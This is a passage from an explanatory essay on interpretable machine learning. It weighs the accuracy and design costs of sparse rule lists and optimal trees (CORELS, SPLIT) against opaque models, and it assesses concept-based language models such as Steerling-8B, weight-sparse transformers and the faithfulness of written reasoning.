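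Miftachov and colleagues offer some evidence that the similarities are meaningful. On a diabetes dataset, they compared KernelICL with a standard method that also averages the five nearest cases but measures distance in the original features. KernelICL was correct for 75.3% of the 154 test patients and the standard method for 68.8%, a difference of ten patients. KernelICL's neighbours also resembled the new patient more closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature. This makes the neighbours more believable as a group but doesn't show why the model chose a particular one.

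The benchmark also compared these networks with boosted trees and random forests, but not with sparse trees, scoring systems or additive models. So neither this study nor Billa and colleagues' compares a fully readable model with a pretrained network on the same tables, which is the comparison that matters most to someone choosing a model. GAMformer, a 2024 additive model whose curves come from a pretrained network in a single pass, would be a natural candidate for such a test.

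### The evidence from images

The usual argument for sparse models doesn't apply to image pixels, but in 2018 Rudin reported that prototype networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. Barnett and colleagues' mammography model and the concept bottleneck models for birds in Alshami and colleagues' benchmark were also nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. On PartImageNet, however, the bottleneck models owed most of their accuracy to leakage, and their accuracy fell sharply when the concepts could only be yes or no. An interpretable model therefore gives up little accuracy if its readable part can carry enough information for the task, and a great deal otherwise.

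Rudin and colleagues infer from the success of interpretable vision networks that vision has Rashomon sets too. This is true in the limited sense that many different networks are about equally accurate, and some of them have a last step that people can read. But a prototype network still needs a full-sized neural network to turn the image into numbers before it can compare the image with its prototypes. Its accuracy shows that developers can make the last step readable without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show that a simple model could do the whole job.

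Rudin's distinction between noisy and noise-free problems also fits photos of chairs better than medical images. Two breast lesions can look alike when only one is cancer, so even a perfect reading of the image would leave some uncertainty. A short score based on the lesion's margin, its size and the patient's age might then come close to the best possible accuracy. But getting the margin from the image still takes either a radiologist's time or a neural network that people can't fully follow.

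## What does it cost to design an interpretable model instead of training an opaque one?

Before a short scoring system can rate a breast lesion, a radiologist or a neural network has to read the lesion's margin, and that takes work. Rudin and colleagues give three reasons why an interpretable model can be much harder to build than an opaque one. Finding the best model may take a lot of computation. Once people can read the model, they discover faults in the data and have to fix them. And the experts may need several attempts to decide what "interpretable" should mean for their problem. Training an opaque model avoids much of this work at the start, but it can cause bigger problems later, often for other people.

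### Why the best small model is hard to find

An analyst who wants the best list of three rules from 100 candidate conditions, such as "more than three prior offences", has 100 choices for the first condition, 99 for the second and 98 for the third. Each rule's prediction and the default prediction can be yes or no, which multiplies the total by 2⁴ and gives about 15.5 million lists. The same calculation gives 5.8 × 10¹¹ lists of five rules. A computer that checked a million lists a second would finish the three-rule lists in 16 seconds and the five-rule lists in almost a week.

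A neural network has far more possible settings than this, yet it is easier to train. Its weights can change by tiny amounts, so an algorithm can calculate which small changes reduce the error, make them, and repeat. A rule is either in the list or not, so it can't be adjusted this way. Rudin and colleagues note that finding the best decision tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. CART avoids the search by choosing one split at a time.

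### How CORELS avoids most of the search

CORELS finds the exact answer without checking most of the lists. It doesn't need to try both predictions for a rule, because the better one is always the more common outcome among the people the rule catches. This alone cuts the number of three-rule lists to check from 15.5 million to 970,200.

CORELS then builds lists from the top and abandons a beginning as soon as it can prove that no list starting that way will beat the best one so far. Suppose each rule adds a penalty of 0.005 to a list's error, and the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, for a total of 0.350. Another list begins with two rules that already give wrong predictions for 34.5% of all the people in the data. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Every list with this beginning therefore has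 a total of at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS can skip them all, including 912,576 five-rule lists, without checking each one.

Other tests remove more of them:

- A rule must decide the outcome for at least a share λ of the people, or it can't be worth its price. With λ = 0.005 and the 6,217 Broward County records in each training set, that means at least 32 people.
- Two beginnings with the same conditions in a different order catch the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. Five conditions can come in 120 orders.
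- Some people have identical features but different outcomes. If 50 defendants look the same on paper and 20 of them were arrested again, every possible list gets at least 20 of them wrong. CORELS counts these unavoidable mistakes in advance.

CORELS examined about 28 million beginnings of rule lists in 36 seconds on a laptop, using the Broward County data and 122 candidate conditions. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and every list of up to ten rules 21 million years. The test for identical people mattered most. Without it, the search ran for two hours without finishing before it reached its memory limit of about 250 gigabytes.

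CORELS usually found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the minute proving that no other list was better. An analyst who doesn't need the proof can stop early. Shorter lists, which are easier to read, also take less time to find. On records of people whom New York police had stopped and searched, the full search took 0.6 seconds when the penalty for each rule was high enough to leave two rules. It took 70 seconds for three rules and about 27 minutes for lists of six to ten. The method may still perform poorly when many relevant features are closely related to one another, because it then has trouble ruling out large parts of the search.

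### Training times

Billa and colleagues gave each model in their benchmark one processor core and at most five minutes for its final training. Optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary decision trees, but they were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. Additive models built from neural networks took the longest of all the methods timed. The researchers had set symbolic regression to always use its full time allowance.

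Billa and colleagues use "interpretability tax" for the extra time needed to build a small tree rather than a larger one. They timed only interpretable methods, so their figure doesn't show how either tree compares with a neural network. Opaque models aren't always quicker to develop. The complex combinations of models that TabPFN-2.5 matches in performance take four hours to tune, although TabPFN-2.5 itself needs no training on a new table.

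The extra time can improve the tree. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), trees built one split at a time are larger on average than optimal trees, or less accurate on new data if both have the same depth limit. In earlier studies, the accuracy gap averaged one to two percentage points and reached ten on some datasets. The near-tie in the benchmark is consistent with this, because the ordinary trees were allowed to be larger.

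A hundredfold slowdown also matters little when the ordinary tree takes a hundredth of a second. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that DL8.5, an optimal method, took between 0.03 and 0.48 seconds on seven small datasets. But on the Splice dataset it took more than an hour, while CART took 0.02 seconds. The likely reason is the number of features, since every extra feature multiplies the possible trees.

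Newer algorithms have reduced this problem. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, observed that choosing one split at a time makes a tree worse mainly when it is done near the top, and very little when it is done near the leaves. For a tree five levels deep, their algorithm, SPLIT, tries every combination of splits in the top two levels and assumes quick, one-at-a-time choices below. It can then go back and improve the lower parts. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and an established optimal method about 1,000, for trees of similar quality. A faster version took about one second. Doubling the number of features multiplies the worst-case work by 32 for a full search of five-level trees, but only by four for the faster version. In exchange for the speed, the analyst gives up proof that the tree is optimal.

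Other researchers have kept the proof that a tree is optimal. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) presents a method that finds optimal three-level trees faster than Quant-BnB, an algorithm from 2022. It is 110 times faster when sorting cases into classes and 40 times faster when predicting a quantity. Another method, ConTree, was about as fast overall, but the new method reaches good trees earlier in the search when they have five or more levels. Large datasets and deep trees remain difficult. For a typical table of medical or criminal-justice data, however, computation is now a small part of what it takes to design an interpretable model.

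Images are different because a prototype network or concept bottleneck still contains a full-sized neural network. Its developers have to do the ordinary training plus the extra work on the readable part. Rudin adds that prototype networks were harder to train than ordinary ones because researchers had not yet worked out equivalent training tricks for them.

### Expert time

Billa and colleagues measured computing time but not the time people spent. Rudin writes that interpretable models can take "significant effort" in domain expertise but doesn't estimate the hours. A fair comparison should also leave out work that both kinds of model need.

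| Work | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome and collect records | Necessary | Necessary |
| Construct meaningful features | Necessary for tables | Useful for tables, often unnecessary for images |
| Choose a definition of interpretability and the constraints | Necessary, often more than once | Unnecessary |
| Label concepts or mark images | Necessary for some neural networks | Unnecessary |
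| Build and check a separate explanation | Unnecessary | Necessary if users want reasons |

The hospital that wants to predict critical illness has to define "critically ill" whichever model it chooses. Much of the work on the New York power grid, such as matching cables to manholes, would also have been necessary for a neural network. The time spent fixing faulty data is harder to attribute. Rudin and colleagues count it as a reason why interpretable models take longer, but the faults are in the data either way, and a team with an opaque model may save the time only because it never finds them.

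Computation can replace some kinds of expert work. The doctor who spent months adding and removing variables by hand was doing a search that RiskSLIM can do in a few minutes for a moderate number of variables. But doctors still had to judge which items were easy to use and which signs made medical sense. Faster searches also help experts apply this kind of judgement. Rudin and colleagues have found it useful to produce many interpretable models, let experts choose among them, and learn from their reasons. Measuring how important each feature is across all the nearly-best trees used to take four hours on the bicycle data. A method by Babbar and colleagues takes just over three minutes and gives almost the same answer.

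Some organisations can't even start designing an interpretable model. Rudin noted that many have no analysts trained to build one, and that the usual software offered little help. The software has improved enough that Billa and colleagues could restrict their benchmark to methods with stable, public implementations, but insurers still have to decide for themselves which curves should be monotonic.

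### Labels

The cost of labels depends mostly on how many cases need them. Barnett and colleagues had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of just 30 mammograms. The concept bottleneck for knee X-rays needed ten grades for every training image. Suppose, for illustration, a radiologist earns $150 an hour, marks an image in two minutes and grades one concept in ten seconds.

| Task | Time | Cost |
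|---|---|---|
| Mark 30 images | 1 hour | $150 |
| Grade 10 concepts on 5,000 images | 139 hours | About $21,000 |
| Check 300 machine-made labels for each of 10 concepts | 8 hours | About $1,250 |

The last row is the argument for letting a vision-language model label the images. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, a random check of 300 would measure the error rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The check would work badly for rare concepts. If only 2% of the images show a bone spur of the highest grade, 300 images contain about six, so the radiologist should also check extra images that the model has given that label. The same number of errors matters more if they follow a pattern, as when Moondream2's answers about redness could depend on which image was on the left.

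Language models can also do some of the design work. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) builds scores for doctors using agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. The paper notes that expert committees agree on many widely used scores instead of calculating them from large datasets, and that whole-number points alone don't make a score practical to use at the bedside. An agent can propose items, write code and test hundreds of versions, so it should save analysts a good deal of time, provided that checking its work takes less time than it saves.

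The remaining checks are mostly about facts outside the data. Somebody has to confirm that each item is available when the doctor needs the prediction, and that nobody could have changed its value after the outcome. In the manhole project, an agent could probably have sorted out the 38 spellings of "service box" quickly. But it could not have learned that repair crews add neutral cables after a fire unless someone had written this down or the agent had asked.

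### Errors in data entry

After a model goes into use, people have to enter data, check it, investigate mistakes and answer complaints. With independent errors at the 1% rate that Rudin supposes for COMPAS, a form with *n* entries has at least one error with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The table applies the same rate to shorter forms and adds a hypothetical agency that handles 10,000 forms a year and takes five seconds to check each entry.

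| Entries on the form | Chance of at least one error | Forms with an error | Hours to check every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (rule list) | 3% | 300 | 42 |
| 9 (Public Safety Assessment) | 9% | 860 | 125 |
| 28 (COMPAS violent-crime score) | 25% | 2,450 | 389 |
| 130 (Rudin's count for COMPAS) | 73% | 7,290 | 1,806 |

At 130 entries, checking would take one full-time employee about a year, compared with a week at three. Many of the errors at 130 entries would be harmless, since one wrong answer may not change a score, but one wrong answer out of three often will.

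The error rate in this example depends on the number of inputs, though, not on whether the model is interpretable. An opaque network with three inputs would have the same 3% error rate as the rule list, and an additive model with 130 curves would have the same 73% as COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues also suggest that agencies could avoid some errors by pulling data automatically from electronic records. Interpretability helps later, when someone has found an error and wants to know whether it changed the result.

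### Audits, explanations and repairs

An organisation that adds an explanation tool to an opaque model has two models to maintain. If an explanation looks odd, the opaque model may be wrong or the explanation may have misdescribed it, and Rudin and colleagues point out that it can be difficult to tell which. A rule list needs no separate explanation, so someone who finds an odd rule only has to check the list itself.

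Opaque models can also make it risky to change the equipment or conditions they work with. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. If a hospital had bought new machines, the network's accuracy could have fallen without staff knowing why. For fertility treatment, Rudin and colleagues cite a warning from Afnan and co-workers that clinics may have to "buy into" conditions like those in which the developers trained the model. Keeping conditions the same is safest because staff can't see when an opaque model has started to go wrong.

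Interpretability removes only part of the work of an audit. An auditor can see in a minute that three rules don't mention race, but still has to compare predictions with arrests to find the rules' uneven errors, as with COMPAS.

### Is a flawed model more expensive than an analyst?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, the time of analysts and computers costs less than a flawed or overly complicated model. Rudin doesn't give figures, but the claim is easy to put in a form that a hospital could test. Leaving aside savings on maintenance, the extra design work pays for itself if

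extra design cost < number of decisions × reduction in the rate of harmful mistakes × cost of a mistake.

If an interpretable model takes 1,000 extra hours of work at $150 an hour, it costs an extra $150,000. If a serious mistake costs $10,000, the model has to prevent 15 mistakes to pay for that work. A hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year could easily recover the cost in the first year, because the model would have to prevent a mistake for only one patient in 3,333. A clinic with 500 patients a year would have to prevent a mistake for 3% of them, so it would do better to borrow a model that someone else has designed. A shop that loses one cent when it shows a customer the wrong advertisement would have to prevent 15 million mistakes. Rudin's claim is therefore plausible when the stakes are high and the model is used on many people.

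The calculation can also favor the opaque model. If the interpretable model made serious mistakes 0.1 percentage points more often, the large hospital would have 50 more each year. The claim depends on interpretable models being about as accurate, or on people using them to find faults they would otherwise miss.

The hospital might instead spend the 1,000 hours testing the opaque model, which would catch some of its faults, but only those that someone thought to test for. The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural network because they feared faults that nobody had noticed. This is a good reason to prefer the readable model when an unexpected fault could kill someone, though we can't tell from one project how often such faults occur or how much harm they do on average.

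Rudin's own example of a harmful flaw is less convincing on this point. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter. Its secret model rated the air as good when other models rated it dangerous and people were reporting ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable. This shows that a bad model can put many people at risk, but nobody outside the company knows what went wrong, so it isn't clear whether an interpretable model would have prevented it.

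### Who pays and who profits

The hospital in this calculation both pays for the design and benefits from fewer mistakes, but in other cases the costs and benefits fall on different people. If a typing error in a risk score keeps a prisoner in jail for extra years, the company that sold the score loses nothing. Such companies have little reason to pay for an analyst's extra hours, however much those hours would save everyone else. Rudin compares them to the credit rating agencies whose judgements about mortgages contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

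Companies that sell models also have a reason to keep them complicated or secret. In 2018, Angelino and colleagues noted that the United States government was paying equivant for COMPAS, although a free rule list was about as accurate on the Broward County records. A company can hardly charge for each prediction from three rules that a judge can memorise, though some companies earn money from interpretable models by selling design work or software.

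Defenders of secrecy reply that people would manipulate a published model. Rudin answers that a model people can manipulate is probably badly designed. If someone improves their credit score by paying off debts, they have also become a better borrower, which is what the lender wants. Rudin's argument holds when the feature causes the outcome and the lender can verify it. It doesn't hold for a question such as how many of a defendant's friends take illegal drugs, because a defendant who knew how the answers were scored could lie. Dropping such questions may be the best remedy, but while they remain in use, secrecy offers some protection.

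Rudin has proposed two mandates to change these incentives. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such cases might count as false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could receive a single payment and release the model to the public, which Rudin expects would appeal to universities and charities.

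It is hard to establish whether an interpretable model that performs equally well exists. A certificate of optimality covers only one class of models with one set of features, so it can't rule out an equally good interpretable model outside that class or with other features. "Equally well" also needs a definition, since a rule list might match COMPAS on yes-or-no accuracy but rank people less well. Rudin also accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. BreezoMeter, for example, might never have built its model if it had been required to publish it.

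The weaker mandate would let organisations introduce a black box as long as they also reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy justified using the black box. Finding a near-optimal decision tree for an ordinary table of data now takes only seconds or minutes. However, a seller would have a strong incentive to put little effort into the interpretable model. Rudin relies on the risk of public criticism to prevent this, which would work much better if outsiders could get the data and build interpretable models themselves.

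### When the opaque model is the better bargain

Even Rudin agrees that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean, complete and free of misleading patterns. An expert would then have little to discover by reading the model. But people often learn whether their data are clean only by trying to interpret a model, as the engineers did with the neutral cables. The argument for a black box is safest when the data come from a controlled source, such as a simulation or a well-tested instrument.

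Low stakes are a better reason to use an opaque model. Rudin and colleagues give advertising as an example, along with tasks where a person can check the result afterwards. If a network outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, a doctor can check the outline and correct it without knowing how the network found it. Rudin and colleagues also accept opaque models for decisions where the explanation would be trivial and the model is completely reliable, such as reporting that a mammogram shows no lesion. But hardly any real model is completely reliable, and the stakes are high if it misses a cancer.

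In the remaining case, nobody knows the right features. Experts can't turn knowledge they don't have into concepts or constraints, so paying for more of their time may achieve nothing. Developers can at least train opaque models to test whether the raw data predict the outcome. If several powerful ones do no better than guessing, the developers learn in a few hours, before asking anyone to label 5,000 images, that they probably need different data.

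## Can language models be built to be interpretable?

Experts can't list the features of language in advance the way a radiologist can name ten things to look for in a knee X-ray. A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The next word of a letter may depend on the letter's subject, its grammar, its tone, or a name mentioned two pages earlier, and nobody can list everything people write about.

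Single words are poor features too, because the effect of a word like "bank" depends on the words around it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) rejected an existing list of 40,000 common words because it misses broader ideas and topics that run over several sentences. Lists made for one task, such as sorting news into sport and business, are too narrow for a model that also reads code and scientific papers.

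Developers have tried making a network compute with a very long list of machine-made concepts. They have also tried removing nearly all of a network's connections so that people can trace the rest.

### How much does a list of concepts leave out?

Researchers often measure language models by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

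Barbiero and colleagues measured the perplexity of the five small language models they had trained on children's stories. Each used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, shrunk to four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One was opaque, one used only its 623 concepts, and three added a residual.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
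| Opaque | 4.2 million | Lowest | No concepts to change |
| Concepts only | 4.9 million | More than ten times the opaque model's | Strongest |
| Unrestricted residual | 9.8 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third of the concepts-only effect |
| Residual trained to avoid concept information, as in Steerling | 6.1 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Weakest |
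| Residual that can't influence how the concepts learn | 6.0 million | Lowest of the four interpretable models | About two-thirds of the concepts-only effect |

If the opaque model had a perplexity of 5, the concepts-only model's would be above 50. This isn't surprising, because after "Lily threw the ball to", concepts such as play and friendship narrow down the topic but don't determine whether the next word is "her", "Tom" or "the".

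The models with residuals came much closer to the opaque one, though they also had more parameters. Switching off the residual in the best interpretable model returned its perplexity to roughly the level of the concepts-only model, so most of its fluency came from the part that people can't read.

The figures on control are harder to compare because the researchers changed concepts in the Steerling-style model differently, by adding a signal to its early layers. By another measure, suppressing a group of concepts in that model reduced the probability of the related words to nearly zero.

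These models have at most ten million parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026, and write only simple stories. They are useful mainly because the researchers trained all five on the same text, which nobody has done with a concept-based model of commercial size.

### Where 33,000 concepts come from

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, in February 2026. It computes with about 33,000 supervised concepts, which have names and labelled examples, and about 101,000 unsupervised ones, which the network forms for itself during training. No team of experts could label enough text for this, so the company built an automatic system called Atlas:

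1. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for things such as its topic, purpose and tone.
2. Software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. Mistral Small rated how well each cluster hung together, and about 17,000 clusters failed.
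3. Mistral Small named and described the remaining clusters. After merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had its library of concepts, 38% of them in science and mathematics.
4. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and then labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages.

The labels apply to whole passages. They tell the model that a passage is partly about investing, without saying which words express it.

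### From concepts to a word

Inside an ordinary language model, a long list of numbers summarises the text so far, and the last layer turns it into a score for every possible token. Steerling first rebuilds this list as a sum:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*,

where *k* comes from the supervised concepts, *u* from the unsupervised ones, and *ε* is a residual. Since the last layer only multiplies and adds, the score for any token splits into the same three parts.

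Suppose the word "risk" gets 2.0 from a concept for investing, 1.5 from one for danger, 1.0 from unsupervised concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Its score is the sum, 5.0, and removing the danger concept at this step would lower it to exactly 3.5, so no separate explanation method has to estimate the effect. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most to part of the answer, followed by a concept for speculative trading by small investors.

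The exact sum covers only the last step. A network with billions of weights computes how strongly each concept applies, and nobody can follow that computation. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions about an output, without claiming that people can understand the entire model.

The unsupervised concepts also have no names until someone works out, after training, what each one does, so interpreting this part of the model is closer to reverse-engineering than to reading a concept bottleneck. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports finding concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode (garbled characters). These are sensible things for a language model to represent, and it is to the design's credit that people could find them.

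Guide Labs measured the share of each prediction that passes through concepts at 87.6%, with the rest coming from the residual. That figure combines supervised and unsupervised concepts, so it doesn't measure how much predictions depend on concepts that had names from the start. The company also tried training without the residual, but put it back because the model's abilities declined too much.

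### What Steerling cost and how well it performs

The main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took 320 A100 chips about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 chip-hours. A second stage added 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. The chip-hours don't include the second stage or the labelling.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. Steerling-8B's score is respectable for a first attempt, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because the models also differ in their data and design.

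Guide Labs' better evidence comes from pairs of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer. The layer made predictions worse, but the company describes the difference as small and constant across model sizes. The company's measures of interpretability improved with more computation. The concept layer's share of the parameters fell from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

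However, even the largest of the small concept models used only about 1/250 as much computation as Steerling. Extrapolating from these small models, Guide Labs predicted that Steerling's loss, which is roughly the logarithm of its perplexity, would be 2.61. It was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12% higher than predicted. The penalty may plausibly stay small at Steerling's size, but Guide Labs did not measure this directly, because it compared Steerling only with other developers' models.

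Steerling is also far behind the leading models of late 2026. It solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test and 44.4% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, while the leading models solve nearly all of both.

### Which concepts does it use?

Barbiero and colleagues, who work outside the company, measured how Steerling-8B's internal output responds to small changes in the input, and how far changes in the concepts account for that response. The score runs from 0, if they account for all of the response, to 1, if they account for none of it.

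The researchers left out the unsupervised concepts and added supervised ones in order of activity. The score fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised total. So the predictions depended almost entirely on a small part of the library, though the test can't show how much the complete model relies on the unsupervised concepts.

Five hundred concepts are still far too many to read for one word. When the researchers kept only the 16 most active, the output depended on only those 16, but the model predicted worse. They don't recommend using it that way. Guide Labs describes a looser limit of 32 supervised and 128 unsupervised concepts per prediction. It isn't obvious how this limit fits with the estimate of 500, but counting the terms in a sum is different from measuring sensitivity to the input.

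People may also want to use concepts to control what a model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts. A language model graded the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 on how well it read.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After the main run, strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
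| After the second stage, strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Special training in the second stage improved control, but only to about the level a plain request had reached before that training. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Internal control may still be useful when a user's prompt can't be trusted, but Guide Labs' test doesn't cover that case.

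### Who checks the labels?

Other language models do most of the checking of whether concept labels fit the text. One model rated the relevance of concepts to passages on a scale of 1 to 5 for 12.2 million pairs, while people rated a sample of 50 passages. Labels derived from the original tags averaged 3.50. Labels from the smaller network, which labelled the training text, averaged 2.94 on new passages. Guide Labs reports success rates of well over 90%, but these are less impressive than they sound because it counts a rating of 2 or higher as a success, and a 2 means the concept is only minimally present.

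The company tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw a list of typical words for each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Machine-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts.

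This is good evidence that the machine can name a list of words. But the check covered only 34 of the 33,000 concepts, and the labelling network can still attach a suitable name to the wrong passages. Barbiero and colleagues' experiments showed that automatic labels can go wrong even for a visual concept as simple as redness. Checking all 33,000 concepts by hand is unrealistic, but an organisation could have its specialists check the few dozen that matter most for its work. A hospital's doctors, for instance, could read a few hundred passages labelled with concepts about drug doses.

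### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process it. Each neuron normally connects to a great many others, but in these models it connects to only a few.

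They then wrote simple tasks and, for each one, pruned the model down to a small circuit that could still do it. The parts of a circuit are as small as single rows and columns of the model's tables of weights, so a person can examine each connection.

One circuit closes quotation marks in Python code. Python lets a programmer begin a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, but it has to end with the same kind. The circuit works in three steps:

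1. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the text, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
3. The model predicts a closing mark of the same kind.

A programmer could have written this procedure by hand. Gao wrote in a post about the work that the circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. But it is unclear how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, a question Daniel Kokotajlo raised in a comment on the announcement. Such goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

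Cost is the other obstacle. Gao called the sparse models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and thought it unlikely that anyone would train frontier models this way directly. Sparse models are presumably expensive partly because ordinary AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers and save little time when most of the numbers are zero. The version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, also reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. The sparse models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so they are better suited to studying how a network can do a simple task than to replacing those models.

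A later paper from a research programme at Anthropic, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. Pruning finds a small set of parts that can do the task, but the complete model may do it another way. Joshi and colleagues' warning about claims to have found *the* mechanism applies here.

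Another follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests whether people can understand individual weights across all the training text, rather than on a chosen task, because a part of the model that does one job in one kind of text may do a different job elsewhere. It relies on an automated system built on a language model, which again raises the question of who checks the system's descriptions.

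### Does written reasoning count?

Many language models write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. Anyone can read this text, and producing it needs no special architecture, but it explains the answer only if the answer depends on it.

Barbiero and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They repeatedly asked it for a prediction with an explanation, then used the same kind of score as for Steerling to measure how much of the prediction's sensitivity to the input the explanation could account for. The scores were consistently above 0.8, where 1 is the worst possible value. They conclude that the information behind the prediction was largely independent of that in the written reasoning.

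This is a good reason not to accept written reasoning as an explanation by itself. But the test makes only small changes to the input, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted a reasoning step or replaced it with a false one. The test also used Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 write out much longer reasoning on hard problems, and their answers may depend on it more, so researchers would need to repeat the test on them.

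### Which definitions do these models satisfy?

The table applies some of the earlier definitions. Most of the verdicts are inferences, but those in the last row follow Barbiero and colleagues.

| Definition | Steerling-8B | Weight-sparse transformer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No | Only for a small circuit | No |
| Decomposability | For named concepts in the last step | For some parts | No |
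| Understandable terms | Possibly | Possibly, for researchers | Possibly, if it helps people predict answers |
| Mechanistic | For the last step | For simple tasks, if the circuits are faithful | No |
| Symmetries | Form and dependence on concepts by design; shared meaning only encouraged in training | None | Fails on dependence |

Barbiero and colleagues do not count the weight-sparse transformer as interpretable, because setting weights to zero restricts how a model computes without determining what its parts mean. A neuron that detects quotation marks has that meaning only because a researcher worked out what it does. Under the mechanistic definition, a model can still be interpretable if researchers have to work out what its parts mean.

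They seem generous in crediting Steerling's design with making outputs depend on concepts alone. Three-quarters of those concepts had no agreed meaning when training ended, and a residual remains. Two inputs with identical named concepts can therefore produce different outputs, as in the greenhouse example, and the small-scale experiment suggests that the named part would produce very poor text on its own.
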